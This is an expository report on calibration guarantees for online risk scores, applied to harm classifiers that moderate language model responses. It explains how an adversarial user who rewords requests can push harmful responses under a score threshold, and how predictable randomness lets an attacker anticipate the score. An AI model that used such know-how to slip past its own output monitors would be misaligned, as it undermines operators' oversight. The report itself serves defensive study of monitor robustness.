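# Calibration guarantees for online risk scores when an adversary chooses the cases

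## Risk scores, calibration and the game against an adversary

Online calibration is the problem of assigning probabilities to a sequence of events so that they match how often the events happen, even if an adversary picks the events to prevent a match. The theory grew out of weather forecasting, but it applies to any system that scores a risk before anyone knows the truth. For example, an algorithm can give each response from a language model a harm score between 0 and 1, and the operator blocks the response if the score exceeds a threshold.

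OpenAI's developer guide *Moderation* describes a service of this kind. It returns a score for each of thirteen categories, including violence, harassment and self-harm. OpenAI advises developers to use the scores as signals for their own policy, not as automatic blocking decisions. In the guide's example, a frame from a war film gets a violence score of about 0.86, which OpenAI describes as the model's confidence. That description doesn't establish that the score is calibrated, which would require about 86 of every 100 images with that score to depict violence.

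Some users of a language model want a harmful response and will reword a request until the response gets a low risk score. A scoring rule that worked on last month's traffic is then applied to requests that these users chose because the rule fails on them.

In this report, a *case* is one item that needs a score, such as a model response. Its *outcome* is 1 if the case is harmful under the operator's policy and 0 if it is not. The *scorer*, called the forecaster in the mathematical papers, is the algorithm that gives each case a probability of being harmful before its outcome is known.

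### Calibration error

*The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (Dawid, 1982) gives the usual illustration of calibration. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if, in the long run, it rains on 30 percent of the days for which he announced a 30 percent chance of rain.

A scorer gives five model responses a risk score of 0.2 and another five a score of 0.6. If one of the first five and three of the second five turn out harmful, the frequencies are 1/5 and 3/5, which match the scores, so the scorer is perfectly calibrated on these ten cases. If instead none of the first five and four of the second five are harmful, the scores in the low group add up to 1 and the outcomes to 0, while the scores in the high group add up to 3 and the outcomes to 4. The totals over all ten cases still agree at 4, but each group is off by 1, so the calibration error is 1 + 1 = 2.

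In general, let $p_t$ be the score and $y_t$ the outcome in round $t$, with one case per round and $T$ rounds in all. For each value $v$ that the scorer has used, add up outcome minus score over the rounds with that score, take the absolute value, and sum over the values:

$$\text{calibration error} = \sum_{v}\Bigl|\sum_{t:\,p_t=v}(y_t-v)\Bigr|$$

*Breaking the $T^{2/3}$ Barrier for Sequential Calibration* (Dagan, Golowich and colleagues, 2024) writes the inner part as $|m_T(v)-v\cdot n_T(v)|$, where $n_T(v)$ is the number of times the scorer used $v$ and $m_T(v)$ is how many of those cases had outcome 1. The calibration error is a count, and it can be as large as $T$, which happens when a scorer always answers 1 and no case is harmful. A guarantee is therefore meaningful only if the error grows more slowly than $T$. Dividing the error by $T$ gives the *average calibration error*, which is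 0.2 in the example.

People who build classifiers call this average the *expected calibration error* (ECE). It is the gap between a score and the frequency of harm among cases with that score, averaged over cases. Gopalan and Hu (2025) state in their survey of the field, *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*, that the calibration error over $T$ rounds equals $T$ times the ECE computed over those rounds with equal weight on each.

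Reported ECE figures match this definition only roughly, because a neural classifier seldom produces the same score twice and evaluators have to group nearby scores into bins. The grouping matters. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026), a paper about guard models (classifiers that judge whether a prompt or a response breaks a safety policy), uses the common formula

$$\text{ECE}=\sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(b)-\text{conf}(b)\bigr|,$$

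where $n_b$ of the $N$ cases fall into bin $b$, and acc and conf are the accuracy and the average confidence in that bin. By this measure one of its guards has an ECE of 4.3 percent. Confidence usually means the probability of whichever label the classifier chose, so a harm score of 0.1 counts as 90 percent confidence in "harmless" and shares a bin with a harm score of 0.9. Errors can then cancel. Suppose the cases at 0.1 are never harmful and equally many cases at 0.9 are harmful 80 percent of the time. Accuracy in the shared bin is 90 percent and so is confidence, and the reported gap is zero, although both harm scores are wrong by 0.1.

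Calibration error measured at exact score values can jump when scores barely change, as Gopalan and Hu show with a two-point example. If half the cases are harmful and every case is scored 0.5, the error is zero. Lowering the harmless cases to 0.49 and raising the harmful ones to 0.51 moves each score by only 0.01, in the right direction, yet the average calibration error jumps to 0.49, because none of the cases scored 0.49 are harmful and all of those scored 0.51 are. Scorers in the online theory avoid the worst of this by using a short list of values fixed in advance, such as 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. Another remedy is to use the smooth calibration error, which treats nearby scores as almost the same.

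A low calibration error also does not make a scorer useful. If 2 percent of responses are harmful, a scorer that gives every response 0.02 is perfectly calibrated, but its scores don't help an operator decide what to block. Foster and Vohra (2011), in *Calibration*, make the point with outcomes that alternate 0, 1, 0, 1. A constant forecast of 0.5 is calibrated in the long run, but forecasts of 0.1, 0.9, 0.1, 0.9 are more useful even though they are not calibrated.

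### From a test set to an arbitrary sequence

Developers commonly measure calibration once, on a labelled test set, and then rely on the result. This assumes that future cases will resemble those in the test set. Gopalan and Hu define perfect calibration relative to a probability distribution over cases, and require that the average outcome be $v$ among cases drawn from that distribution with score $v$. A score of 0.1 therefore stays correct only while one in ten of the cases that receive it is harmful.

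Suppose a test set holds 1,000 responses with a score of 0.1, and 100 of them are harmful. After deployment the same mixture arrives, but a user also finds a wording that draws out harmful responses with a score of 0.1, and uses it to get 400 more. Now 500 of the 1,400 responses are harmful, about 36 percent, even though the classifier has not changed.

Less hostile events have the same effect. OpenAI warns that it will keep upgrading the model behind its moderation service, and that policies built on the scores may need recalibration over time. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (2024) includes separate measurements on an adversarial test set. But that test set is a fixed sample of old attacks, and the next attacker can use different ones.

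Dawid's theorem has a related weakness, in that it gives no guarantee if outcomes don't follow the forecaster's own probability distribution. He considered a forecaster who holds a coherent distribution over everything that might occur, announces a probability each day, and then learns what happened. Dawid proved that if a rule selects days before their outcomes are known, and the set of selected days keeps growing, the forecaster must believe with probability one that the average forecast and the actual frequency on those days will converge. He himself noted the awkward consequence that a coherent forecaster has to dismiss the possibility of being miscalibrated, however strong the evidence.

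In *Asymptotic Calibration*, Foster and Vohra (1998) asked whether a forecaster can match the frequencies in an arbitrary sequence of events, without assuming a distribution. They treated this as a game against Nature. Nature wins if the forecaster may not randomise, because an opponent who can compute the next forecast can choose the outcome that contradicts it. Randomising lets the forecaster bring the stated and observed probabilities arbitrarily close together. Their 2011 retrospective adds that the sequence may even depend on earlier forecasts and outcomes. The result therefore does not require a stable process, and it can cover a user who is trying to break the scores.

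### The order of play

Before the first round the scorer fixes its list of possible score values. Each round then has three steps.

1. The adversary chooses a case, and the scorer sees it.
2. From the case and the history, the scorer computes a probability for each value on its list and draws the score at random with those probabilities.
3. The outcome is revealed. The adversary settled it without seeing the draw in step 2. Both sides add the score and the outcome to the history.

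Papers describe this game differently. *Explicit Asymptotic Bounds for Sequential Calibration Beyond $T^{2/3}$* (2026) has the two sides move simultaneously and leaves out the case. *Calibration Error for Decision Making* (2024) explains that simultaneous moves lose no generality because the score and the outcome may each depend on the past but not on each other. What matters is that the scorer does not know how likely the adversary is to choose a 1, and the adversary does not know which score will be drawn. A guarantee is then a bound on the calibration error, averaged over both sides' random choices, that holds for any adversary strategy.

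The theory requires that the outcome not depend on the draw. In moderation the outcome is in a sense settled before the draw, since the response already exists and either breaks the policy or does not. The condition can still fail if a human supplies the label, because a reviewer who sees a score of 0.7 may lean towards "harmful" as a result. Hiding the score from the reviewer restores the condition. Step 3 also assumes that somebody labels every case, which is much more demanding.

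An *adaptive adversary* chooses each case and outcome after seeing all past scores and outcomes. It may also know the algorithm, in which case it can work out the probability of each possible next score but not which score will be drawn. For example, it may know that the next score will be 0.3 with probability 0.6 and 0.4 with probability 0.4. Gupta and Ramdas (2022), in *Faster online calibration without randomization*, describe the same adversary as one who sees everything the forecaster does except the randomisation.

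An *oblivious adversary* may know the algorithm too but fixes the whole sequence before the first round, so the scores cannot influence it. The sequence can still be random, and Dagan and colleagues describe such an adversary as a probability distribution over complete sequences of outcomes. Someone who runs a prepared file of a thousand prompts and never looks at the results is oblivious, while someone who watches which responses get through and rewords the other prompts is adaptive.

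*A Matching Lower Bound for Online Smooth Calibration* (2026) notes that every oblivious adversary is a special case of an adaptive one. A guarantee against adaptive adversaries therefore also holds against oblivious ones, and the smallest error a scorer can guarantee is never larger against oblivious adversaries than against adaptive ones. A lower bound is stronger when it is proved with an oblivious adversary, because an adaptive adversary can force any error that an oblivious one can. Most real attackers know less than the adaptive adversary does. For example, a user of a moderated chatbot typically learns whether a response was blocked, but not its exact score or official label.

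### Choosing cases and choosing outcomes

A user chooses a request, the language model writes a response, and the policy determines whether that response counts as harmful, so the user does not choose the outcome directly. The adversary in the theory has more power than a user. In the game that Dagan and colleagues study, there are no cases, and the adversary chooses a 0 or a 1 as the outcome in each round. *Estimating Uncertainty Online Against an Adversary* (2016) observes that most of the older literature has the same form, in which the next outcome is predicted from past outcomes alone.

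The simplification does not invalidate upper bounds on the error. Whatever a user does, the result is a sequence of zeros and ones, each set without knowledge of the current draw. The theory's adversary could have produced the same sequence by choosing the outcomes directly, so a bound that holds against every such adversary also holds against the user. The same is true for thousands of users sharing one scorer, because their combined traffic is again one sequence. The bound still holds if the policy changes partway through, provided the operator defines "harmful" as "harmful under the policy in force at the time", because it does not depend on similar cases getting similar labels.

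Lower bounds do not transfer as easily. A proof that no scorer can beat a certain error constructs an adversary whose outcomes the scorer cannot predict from the history. A user imitating that adversary has to submit cases, which the scorer can read. The user cannot make a recipe for lentil soup count as harmful (outcome 1) under an ordinary harm policy, so a scorer that recognises the recipe can safely answer 0. To have the full power of the theoretical adversary, a user would need, in every round, a harmful and a harmless response that the scorer cannot tell apart, and would need to know which is which. Such pairs are presumably common near the border of a policy and rare far from it. The user also controls the response only indirectly, through a request that the model may answer in several ways.

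A scorer that uses the content well may therefore do better against real users than the lower bounds allow in the abstract game. How much better depends on how well it separates harmful from harmless cases. That varies with the classifier and the traffic, so it can't be derived from a theorem that considers only outcomes.

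## How a small random adjustment keeps scores calibrated

A scorer can stay calibrated with very little randomness. Choosing randomly between two neighbouring scores, such as 0.35 and 0.45, is enough, provided the adversary sets the outcome without knowing which score was chosen.

### Why predictable scores fail

Suppose the scorer uses no randomness, so anyone who knows its rule, the case and the history can compute the score. The adversary then chooses outcome 1 if the score is below 1/2 and outcome 0 otherwise.

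Each case with a score $v$ below 1/2 turns out harmful and adds $1-v$, which is more than 1/2, to the gap at $v$. Each case with a score of 1/2 or more turns out harmless and adds $v$, which is at least 1/2. Cases with the same score all miss in the same direction, so nothing cancels:

$$\text{calibration error}=\sum_{t=1}^{T}|y_t-p_t|\;\ge\;\frac{T}{2}.$$

Over a million cases, the total error is at least 500,000. Learning from past cases doesn't help the rule, because if it responds to a run of harmful cases at 0.4 by raising its score to 0.6, the adversary chooses harmless cases next.

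David Oakes and Philip Dawid published this counterexample in 1985. Vovk and Shafer (2005), in *Good randomized sequential probability forecasting is always possible*, trace the argument back at least to Hilary Putnam in 1963. Vovk (2006), in *Defensive forecasting and competitive on-line prediction*, points out that the sequence of outcomes looks computable, so some other forecaster could get every outcome right, even though the scorer whose own scores determine the outcomes is wrong every time.

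Randomising between two scores helps because the same outcome can worsen the first score's record and improve the second's. Foster and Vohra quote the statistician Mark Schervish, who made the similar point that the more forecasts nature tries to discredit at once, the more chances forecasters have to look good.

### Foster's algorithm

By the late 1990s there were several proofs that a randomising forecaster can be calibrated on every sequence. Foster (1999) added another in *A Proof of Calibration Via Blackwell's Approachability Theorem*, partly because its algorithm randomises only between two forecasts that are very close to each other.

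The algorithm splits the range from 0 to 1 into $m$ buckets of equal width. Bucket $i$ runs from $(i-1)/m$ to $i/m$, and its score is the midpoint. With $m=10$ the possible scores are 0.05, 0.15 and so on up to 0.95. For each bucket the scorer keeps two running tallies over the past rounds in which it used that bucket:

$$\text{over}(i)=\sum_{t\text{ in bucket }i}\Bigl(y_t-\frac{i}{m}\Bigr),\qquad \text{under}(i)=\sum_{t\text{ in bucket }i}\Bigl(\frac{i-1}{m}-y_t\Bigr).$$

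If over($i$) is positive, the frequency of harm in the bucket is above the bucket's upper edge, and the score has been too low. If under($i$) is positive, the frequency is below the lower edge, and the score has been too high. When the frequency lies inside the bucket, neither tally is positive. They can't both be positive, because they sum to $-n_i/m$, where $n_i$ is the number of cases in the bucket.

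In each round the scorer does the following.

1. If some bucket has no positive tally, the scorer uses that bucket.
2. Otherwise it finds two neighbouring buckets, $i$ and $i+1$, with over($i$) and under($i+1$) both positive. It draws bucket $i$ with probability

$$q=\frac{\text{under}(i+1)}{\text{over}(i)+\text{under}(i+1)}$$

and bucket $i+1$ with the remaining probability.

3. Once it learns the outcome, it updates the tallies of the bucket it used.

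An unused bucket has both tallies at zero, so it qualifies in step 1. The scorer therefore spends some rounds at the start trying out buckets.

Suitable neighbours for step 2 always exist. The lower edge of bucket 1 is 0, and no frequency can be below 0, so under(1) is never positive. Likewise, the upper edge of bucket $m$ is 1, so over($m$) is never positive. When the scorer reaches step 2, every bucket has exactly one positive tally, which must be over(1) in the first bucket and under($m$) in the last. Going up from bucket 1, the positive tally must therefore switch from "over" to "under" at some point, and the two buckets on either side of the first switch are the neighbours.

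*Approachability, Regret and Calibration; implications and equivalences* (2013) notes that a binary search finds the pair quickly. The scorer checks the middle bucket, moves to the upper half if "over" is positive there, moves to the lower half if "under" is positive, and stops if neither is. With 100 buckets, this takes about seven steps. The trick does not extend to problems with more than two outcomes.

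### One round in numbers

Suppose $m=10$ and every bucket has a positive tally, with over(4) = 2 and under(5) = 3. Bucket 4 covers 0.3 to 0.4 and has too many harmful cases for its score of 0.35, while bucket 5 covers 0.4 to 0.5 and has too few for its score of 0.45. The scorer draws bucket 4 with probability 3/(2+3) = 0.6 and bucket 5 with probability 0.4.

If the outcome is 1, bucket 4 gets worse when drawn, because over(4) rises by 1 − 0.4 = 0.6. Bucket 5 gets better when drawn, because under(5) falls by 0.6. Weighting each change by its probability and by the size of the existing tally gives

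$$0.6\times 2\times 0.6=0.72\quad\text{against}\quad 0.4\times 3\times 0.6=0.72.$$

If the outcome is 0, over(4) falls by 0.4 when bucket 4 is drawn and under(5) rises by 0.4 when bucket 5 is drawn:

$$0.6\times 2\times 0.4=0.48\quad\text{against}\quad 0.4\times 3\times 0.4=0.48.$$

Whatever the adversary chooses, the expected worsening of one bucket's record equals the expected improvement in the other's. The weights are the sizes of the tallies because the proof uses the sum of the tallies' squares, and a small change to a tally changes its square in proportion to the tally's size. Here the squares sum to 4 + 9 = 13 before the round. Their expected sum afterwards is 13.36 if the outcome is 1 and 13.16 if it is 0. The increases, 0.36 and 0.16, are the squares of the steps 0.6 and 0.4.

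If the adversary keeps choosing outcome 1, under(5) shrinks each time the scorer draws bucket 5. Once under(5) is no longer positive, the scorer uses bucket 5 under step 1 until over(5) becomes positive, and then the process repeats one bucket higher. A long run of harmful cases therefore raises the score one bucket at a time.

Foster and Hart (2021), in *Forecast-Hedging and Calibration*, call this kind of cancellation forecast hedging, by analogy with hedging in finance. Their algorithm for binary events is closely related. It keeps an average error for each point of a grid, finds neighbouring points whose errors have opposite signs, and chooses between them at random, with probabilities that make the expected past error zero. This amounts to drawing a straight line between the two errors and finding where it crosses zero. With tallies of +2 at 0.35 and −3 at 0.45, the line crosses zero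 at 0.39, which is also the average of the scorer's random score in the example.

The algorithm described so far does not use the content of the case it scores. Foster and Hart call "forecasting" a misnomer for this procedure and suggest "backcasting", because it only repairs its past record. On its own, it cannot distinguish a recipe from instructions for a weapon, so its value for moderation depends on combining it with a classifier that can.

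### How large the error can get

Let the *excess* of a bucket be its positive tally, or zero if it has none. The excess measures how far outcomes have strayed beyond the bucket's edges, whereas the calibration error uses the midpoint. Since the midpoint is $1/(2m)$ from either edge, switching from the edge to the midpoint adds at most $1/(2m)$ per case. Over all $T$ cases,

$$\text{calibration error}\;\le\;\sum_{i=1}^{m}\text{excess}(i)+\frac{T}{2m}.$$

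To bound the first term, consider how the sum of the squared excesses changes in one round. If the scorer used step 1, the bucket had no excess before the round and can have at most 1 after it, so the sum grows by at most 1. If the scorer used step 2, let $d=y_t-i/m$ be the outcome minus the edge that the two buckets share. Drawing bucket $i$ changes over($i$) by $d$, and drawing bucket $i+1$ changes under($i+1$) by $-d$. The expected change in the sum of squares is then at most

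$$2d\,\bigl[\,q\cdot\text{over}(i)-(1-q)\cdot\text{under}(i+1)\,\bigr]+d^2 .$$

The choice of $q$ makes the bracket zero, and $d^2$ is at most 1. (The formula is an upper bound because a tally can drop below zero. The bucket's other tally may then become positive, but it will be smaller than the drop below zero.)

The expected sum of squares therefore grows by at most 1 a round and is at most $T$ after $T$ rounds. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, $m$ numbers whose squares add up to $T$ can themselves add up to at most $\sqrt{mT}$. This gives

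$$\mathbb{E}[\text{calibration error}]\;\le\;\sqrt{mT}+\frac{T}{2m}.$$

More buckets make the scores finer, which reduces the second term, but they leave fewer cases for correcting the error in each bucket, which increases the first. For a million cases, the trade-off is as follows.

| Buckets | $\sqrt{mT}$ | $T/(2m)$ | Bound on calibration error | Bound on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3,162 | 50,000 | 53,162 | 0.053 |
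| 100 | 10,000 | 5,000 | 15,000 | 0.015 |
| 1,000 | 31,623 | 500 | 32,123 | 0.032 |

The bound is smallest at $m=T^{1/3}$, where it equals $1.5\,T^{2/3}$. The average calibration error is then at most $1.5\,T^{-1/3}$, which is 0.15 after a thousand cases, 0.015 after a million and 0.0015 after a billion. Each tenfold reduction in this bound takes a thousand times as many labelled cases. Newer methods achieve an exponent somewhat smaller than 2/3.

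An operator who doesn't know $T$ in advance can run the algorithm in stages, each twice as long as the last, and restart it with more buckets each time. Gupta and Ramdas use the same doubling method for a variant of Foster's algorithm. The errors of the stages form a geometric series, so the total error is still of order $T^{2/3}$, with a larger constant.

The error guarantee also weakens as the number of possible outcomes grows. In *Complexity-Based Approach to Calibration with Checking Rules*, Foster, Rakhlin and colleagues obtain an average error of order $T^{-1/(k+1)}$ for $T$ cases and $k$ outcomes, which is $T^{-1/3}$ for two outcomes and $T^{-1/4}$ for three. With a million cases, the error is about 0.01 for two outcomes and 0.03 for three, ignoring constant factors. A service that scores violence, harassment and self-harm separately avoids the slower rate by running one binary scorer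 for each category.

### What the bound says about a single score

An operator who blocks responses above 0.9 cares more about the buckets near that threshold than about the average over all buckets. The proof also bounds the excess in each bucket. The expected square of any bucket's excess is at most $T$, so the expected excess is at most $\sqrt{T}$, or 1,000 in a million rounds.

An excess of 1,000 matters more in a bucket the scorer used less often. In a bucket with 100,000 cases, it puts the frequency of harm 0.01 outside the bucket's edges. In a bucket with 10,000 cases it puts the frequency 0.1 outside, and in a bucket with 1,000 cases the bound allows any frequency. The buckets can't all have excesses this large at once, because the squares of the excesses have an expected sum of at most a million. Spread evenly over 100 buckets, that is 10,000 per bucket, or an excess of about 100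 each. But the proof doesn't rule out an adversary concentrating the error in the bucket that matters most to the operator.

The half-width term causes a different problem when harm is rare. Suppose 2 percent of responses are harmful, independently of each other, and the scorer has ten buckets. That frequency falls in the bottom bucket, so the scorer eventually gives nearly every response that bucket's midpoint, 0.05. This score is two and a half times the true risk, but the average error of about 0.03 is still within the 0.05 that ten buckets permit. Scoring rare harm accurately therefore requires narrower buckets near zero, which require more cases.

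All these bounds are averages over the scorer's random draws, so an unlucky run can do worse. For a single bucket, the bound on the expected square implies that the chance of an excess of 10,000 or more in a million rounds is at most 1 percent. Foster and Hart prove a stronger guarantee for the long run, that the average calibration error of their procedures ends up within the promised limit with probability one.

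### Hart's minimax argument

Four years before Foster published his algorithm, Sergiu Hart had found a much shorter proof that a calibrated scorer exists. He came up with it at a lecture Foster gave in Jerusalem in 1995, and *Calibrated Forecasts* (Hart, 2022) gives it in full. A scorer that knows the adversary's strategy can compute the probability $p$ of outcome 1 in each round, given the history, and announce $p$ rounded to the nearest of $N$ midpoints. Rounding adds at most $1/(2N)$ to the average calibration error. Hart shows that random variation in the outcomes adds at most $\tfrac12\sqrt{N/T}$ in expectation, so the expected total is at most $1/N$ when $T$ is at least $N^3$. The scorer therefore has a good reply to any strategy of the adversary, provided it knows that strategy. Because the game has finitely many rounds and scores, von Neumann's minimax theorem then guarantees a single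 randomised strategy that achieves the same bound against every adversary, even when the scorer doesn't know the adversary's strategy.

People found the reversal hard to believe. By Hart's account, several journals rejected Foster and Vohra's original paper without review because the result "cannot be true", and seven years passed between the technical report and publication. The reversal is valid here because the game is finite and both sides may randomise. In general, having a reply to each strategy doesn't imply that there is a single reply that works against all of them.

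For a million cases and 100 scores, Hart's bound is 10,000, compared with 15,000 for the bucket algorithm. Hart's theorem gives a better constant but does not show how to construct the strategy, and finding it by writing out the whole game is infeasible. Foster and Vohra count $(k+1)^{2^T-1}$ deterministic strategies for a forecaster who chooses among $k+1$ scores and looks only at past outcomes. For 11 scores and 20 rounds, this number has more than a million digits. Foster's algorithm needs only two tallies per bucket and, in some rounds, one random draw.

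Hart also explains why this argument cannot improve on $T^{2/3}$. If the adversary draws its probabilities uniformly between 0 and 1, a scorer that rounds them uses each of its $N$ scores about $T/N$ times. Reducing the chance error to $1/N$ takes about $N^2$ cases per score, or $N^3$ in all. This limit applies to scorers that round to a fixed, evenly spaced grid, so other methods might do better.

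Vovk and Shafer use the same theorem to prove that a forecaster who may randomise can pass any given set of statistical tests, of which calibration is only one. They treat each test as a betting strategy for a sceptic, who refutes the forecaster by becoming infinitely rich at the odds the forecasts imply. The sceptic can run many strategies at once by dividing his starting capital among them, though Vovk and Shafer caution that each strategy then takes longer to make him rich.

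### If the adversary learns the draw

The hedge in Foster's algorithm works only if the outcome does not depend on the draw. In the example with over(4) = 2 and under(5) = 3, suppose the adversary sees which bucket was drawn before choosing the outcome. It picks 1 after bucket 4, raising over(4) to 2.6, and 0 after bucket 5, raising under(5) to 3.4, so both draws make the record worse. The expected sum of squares rises by 2.68 instead of by 0.36 or 0.16. This rise gets larger as the tallies grow, so the bound of 1 per round fails.

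No other way of randomising would help if the adversary sees each score before choosing the outcome. The adversary can then play the Oakes–Dawid strategy against the score actually drawn, and the calibration error is again at least $T/2$. Foster and Hart (2018), in *Smooth Calibration, Leaky Forecasts, Finite Recall, and Nash Dynamics*, call scores that become known too early "leaky" and conclude that no procedure is calibrated in this setting.

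The draw only has to stay secret until the outcome is settled. Vovk and Shafer describe randomisation in just these terms, as a way to conceal each forecast until the forecaster's opponent has announced the outcome. Publishing the score afterwards does no damage, since an adaptive adversary knows all past scores anyway. In moderation the danger comes from randomness that someone can predict. If the scorer uses a pseudo-random generator with a guessable seed, an attacker can compute the next draw before choosing what to submit, and the scorer is then as predictable as one with no randomness at all. (An attacker who resubmits the same content to get a new draw exploits a different weakness.)

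Even a complete leak does limited damage to Foster's algorithm, because the two scores it might draw are so close together. In Foster and Hart's weather example, it rains on 10 of the 200 days with a forecast of 30.01 percent and on 80 of the 100 days with a forecast of 29.99 percent. Each forecast is badly wrong on its own, but together they were followed by rain on 90 of 300 days, which is exactly 30 percent. An adversary who knows the draw can push the errors of two neighbouring scores in opposite directions, but the errors largely cancel if the evaluator pools nearby scores. Foster and Hart state that Foster's algorithm keeps its smooth calibration error small even when its scores leak, and entirely deterministic scorers can do the same.

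### Announcing two scores instead of drawing one

Gupta and Ramdas avoid the need for secrecy by changing what the scorer announces. In their version of the game, the scorer may name two scores at most one bucket width apart, for example 0.35 and 0.45, and the adversary sees both before choosing the outcome. The round counts towards the score closer to the outcome, which is the lower one if the outcome is 0 and the higher one if it is 1. The width must be limited because a scorer allowed to announce 0 and 1 together would always be right.

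Their algorithm is Foster's without the coin flip. If a bucket has no positive tally, the scorer announces its midpoint alone. Otherwise it finds the same two neighbours as before and announces both midpoints. Outcome 0 goes to the lower bucket, where harm has been too frequent, and outcome 1 goes to the upper bucket, where it has been too rare, so whichever outcome the adversary chooses reduces a positive tally. An excess can arise only when a tally crosses zero, and one step changes a tally by at most 1, so no bucket's excess exceeds 1.

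The excesses of all buckets then add up to at most $m$, with certainty and at all times. For a million cases and 100 buckets, this bound is 100, compared with 10,000 for random draws. Adding the 5,000 for measuring at midpoints gives 5,100, or 0.0051 per case. Gupta and Ramdas also prove that, with the number of buckets held fixed, a scorer that announces single random scores can't guarantee that its average excess over the allowance of $1/(2m)$ falls faster than $1/\sqrt{T}$, whereas with two scores it falls as $1/T$.

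The comparison favors intervals because the scorer gets credit for the better of two answers after the outcome is known. Gupta and Ramdas argue that a forecast such as "0.3 plus or minus a little" is almost as useful in practice as a single number, and they compare its ends to the slightly different prices at which a dealer buys and sells. That is reasonable for a reader who wants a rough idea of the risk, but less so for an operator who blocks at 0.4, receives an interval from 0.35 to 0.45, and must act before knowing the outcome. A fixed rule such as "always use the upper end" turns the interval back into a single predictable score, which the Oakes–Dawid adversary can defeat.

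### Allowing only continuous tests

Vovk keeps the single, predictable score and weakens the test instead. He calls randomisation and continuity two natural "cheats" that get around Dawid's example, and he prefers continuity. In his version of the betting game, a sceptic first announces a function $S(p)$, the size of the bet he will make if the forecast is $p$. A positive bet pays if the outcome is 1 and a negative bet pays if it is 0. The forecaster then announces $p$, the outcome follows, and the sceptic's capital changes by

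$$S(p)\,(y-p).$$

If the forecaster is predictable, a sceptic working with the adversary can bet on 1 whenever $p$ is below 1/2 and on 0 otherwise. Vovk and Shafer show that he can double his capital every round this way, so after 20 rounds he has more than a million times his starting capital. When $p$ reaches 1/2, his bet jumps from positive to negative without passing through zero.

Vovk requires $S$ to be continuous, which rules out the jump. The forecaster can then always stop the sceptic from gaining. If $S(p)=0$ for some $p$, the forecaster announces that $p$, and the sceptic's capital does not change. If $S$ is never zero, then by continuity it has the same sign everywhere. The forecaster announces 1 if $S$ is always positive and 0 if it is always negative, so the sceptic can only lose or break even, whatever the outcome. Vovk calls this method *defensive forecasting*.

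How much this achieves depends on what the sceptic bets on. A sceptic who bets only on the overall average can't detect a forecaster who starts at 1/2 and then always repeats the previous outcome. The total of outcomes minus forecasts never exceeds 1/2 in size, even if the outcomes alternate between 0 and 1 and every forecast after the first is wrong. A useful test must therefore compare outcomes with forecasts at particular scores.

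Vovk's main algorithm, K29, does this by making the bet a weighted sum of past errors,

$$S(p)=\sum_{i<t}k\bigl((p,x_t),(p_i,x_i)\bigr)\,(y_i-p_i),$$

where $x_i$ is the information available about case $i$, and $k$ measures how similar a past case and its score are to the present case and the candidate score $p$. The algorithm looks for a $p$ at which the errors on similar past cases balance out. Unlike the bucket algorithm, it can take the content of a case into account.

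One way to check forecasts near 0.3 is to weight each error by a tent-shaped function that is 1 at a score of 0.3 and falls linearly to 0 at 0.25 and 0.35. K29 guarantees that the weighted errors over $T$ rounds add up to at most a constant times $\sqrt{T}$, where the constant grows with the steepness of the tent. With one of the similarity measures that Vovk gives as examples, the limit for this tent is about 8,400 in a million rounds. Halving the tent's width raises it to about 11,900. A test that counts only forecasts of exactly 0.3 would need an infinitely steep tent, for which K29 gives no guarantee, and the Oakes–Dawid counterexample shows that it cannot give one.

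## How small the calibration error can be made

Foster's bucket algorithm keeps the expected calibration error below $1.5\,T^{2/3}$, and for more than twenty years nobody could prove a bound with a smaller exponent. Several proofs have since lowered the exponent, but by so little that the bucket algorithm remains the practical choice. An operator who measures calibration less strictly, by treating nearby scores as almost the same, can get an error of order $\sqrt T$ from a simple deterministic scorer.

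Rates such as $T^{2/3}$ describe how fast the error grows, but they leave out constant factors, so they give only rough figures for a particular number of cases.

### Why honest scores are not the best scores

Hart's minimax proof uses a scorer that knows the adversary's probability of harm in each round and announces it, rounded to one of about $T^{1/3}$ values. Qiao and Valiant (2020), in *Stronger Calibration Lower Bounds via Sidestepping*, show how a scorer can get a lower calibration error by announcing scores that differ from the true probabilities. Suppose the adversary divides a million cases into 100 blocks of 10,000. Cases are harmful with probability 0.01 in the first block, 0.02 in the second, and so on up to 1. A scorer that announces the true probabilities uses a different score for each block. In a typical block, the number of harmful cases differs from its expected value by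 about 30 by chance. These errors can't cancel because they belong to different scores, so they add up to a calibration error of about 3,100. If the scorer instead gives every case 0.505, errors from different blocks can cancel, and the expected calibration error is about 330, although the score in the last block is wrong by almost 0.5.

A scorer can also cancel earlier calibration errors by deliberately giving inaccurate scores. Suppose the outcomes in the first third of the sequence are fair coin tosses, the cases in the second third are all harmful and those in the last third are all harmless. The scorer gives 0.5 during the coin tosses, and 300 fewer cases turn out to be harmful than that score implies. It then gives 0.5 to the first 600 cases of the second third, although they are known to be harmful. Each reduces the shortfall by 0.5, so the error at 0.5 disappears. The scorer gives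 1 to the remaining harmful cases and 0 to the harmless ones, and finishes with a calibration error of zero.

Qiao and Valiant call this a cover-up. Every known method with an exponent below 2/3 relies on it. This is a drawback for content moderation, because the scorer may give a middling score to a response it can identify as harmful, only to offset earlier calibration errors.

### Adversaries that prevent repairs

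If the outcomes are fair coin tosses and the scorer always answers 0.5, the number of harmful cases in a million typically differs from half a million by about 400. For $T$ cases, this error is of order $\sqrt T$, which was the best known lower bound for a long time. Qiao and Valiant raised the bound to $T^{0.528}$ with two techniques that make errors harder to repair.

One technique is *early stopping*, in which the adversary waits until the running calibration error reaches some value $B$. At that moment, either the scores that have been too low or the scores that have been too high account for at least $B/2$ of the error. If the low scores do, the adversary makes every remaining case harmful. A harmful case never lowers the total of outcomes minus scores, so no later score can reduce the error from the low scores, and the final error is at least $B/2$. This defeats the scorer that always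 answers 0.505, because its running error is already about 94,000 after the first quarter of the blocks.

The other technique is *sidestepping*, in which the adversary chooses new probabilities that make old errors worse. It starts with a probability of 1/2. If harm is too frequent for the scores near 1/2, the adversary moves up to 3/4, where using the old score again would add to its error. If harm is too rare, it moves down to 1/4. From 3/4 it moves to 7/8 or 5/8 by the same rule. But the range of useful probabilities halves with each move. In a game of a million rounds, it is only a millionth wide after about 20 moves, and the scorer can then use a single score for all remaining rounds. To force more error this way, the adversary has to return to parts of the range it has left and accept that the scorer will repair some errors.

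### The sign-preservation game

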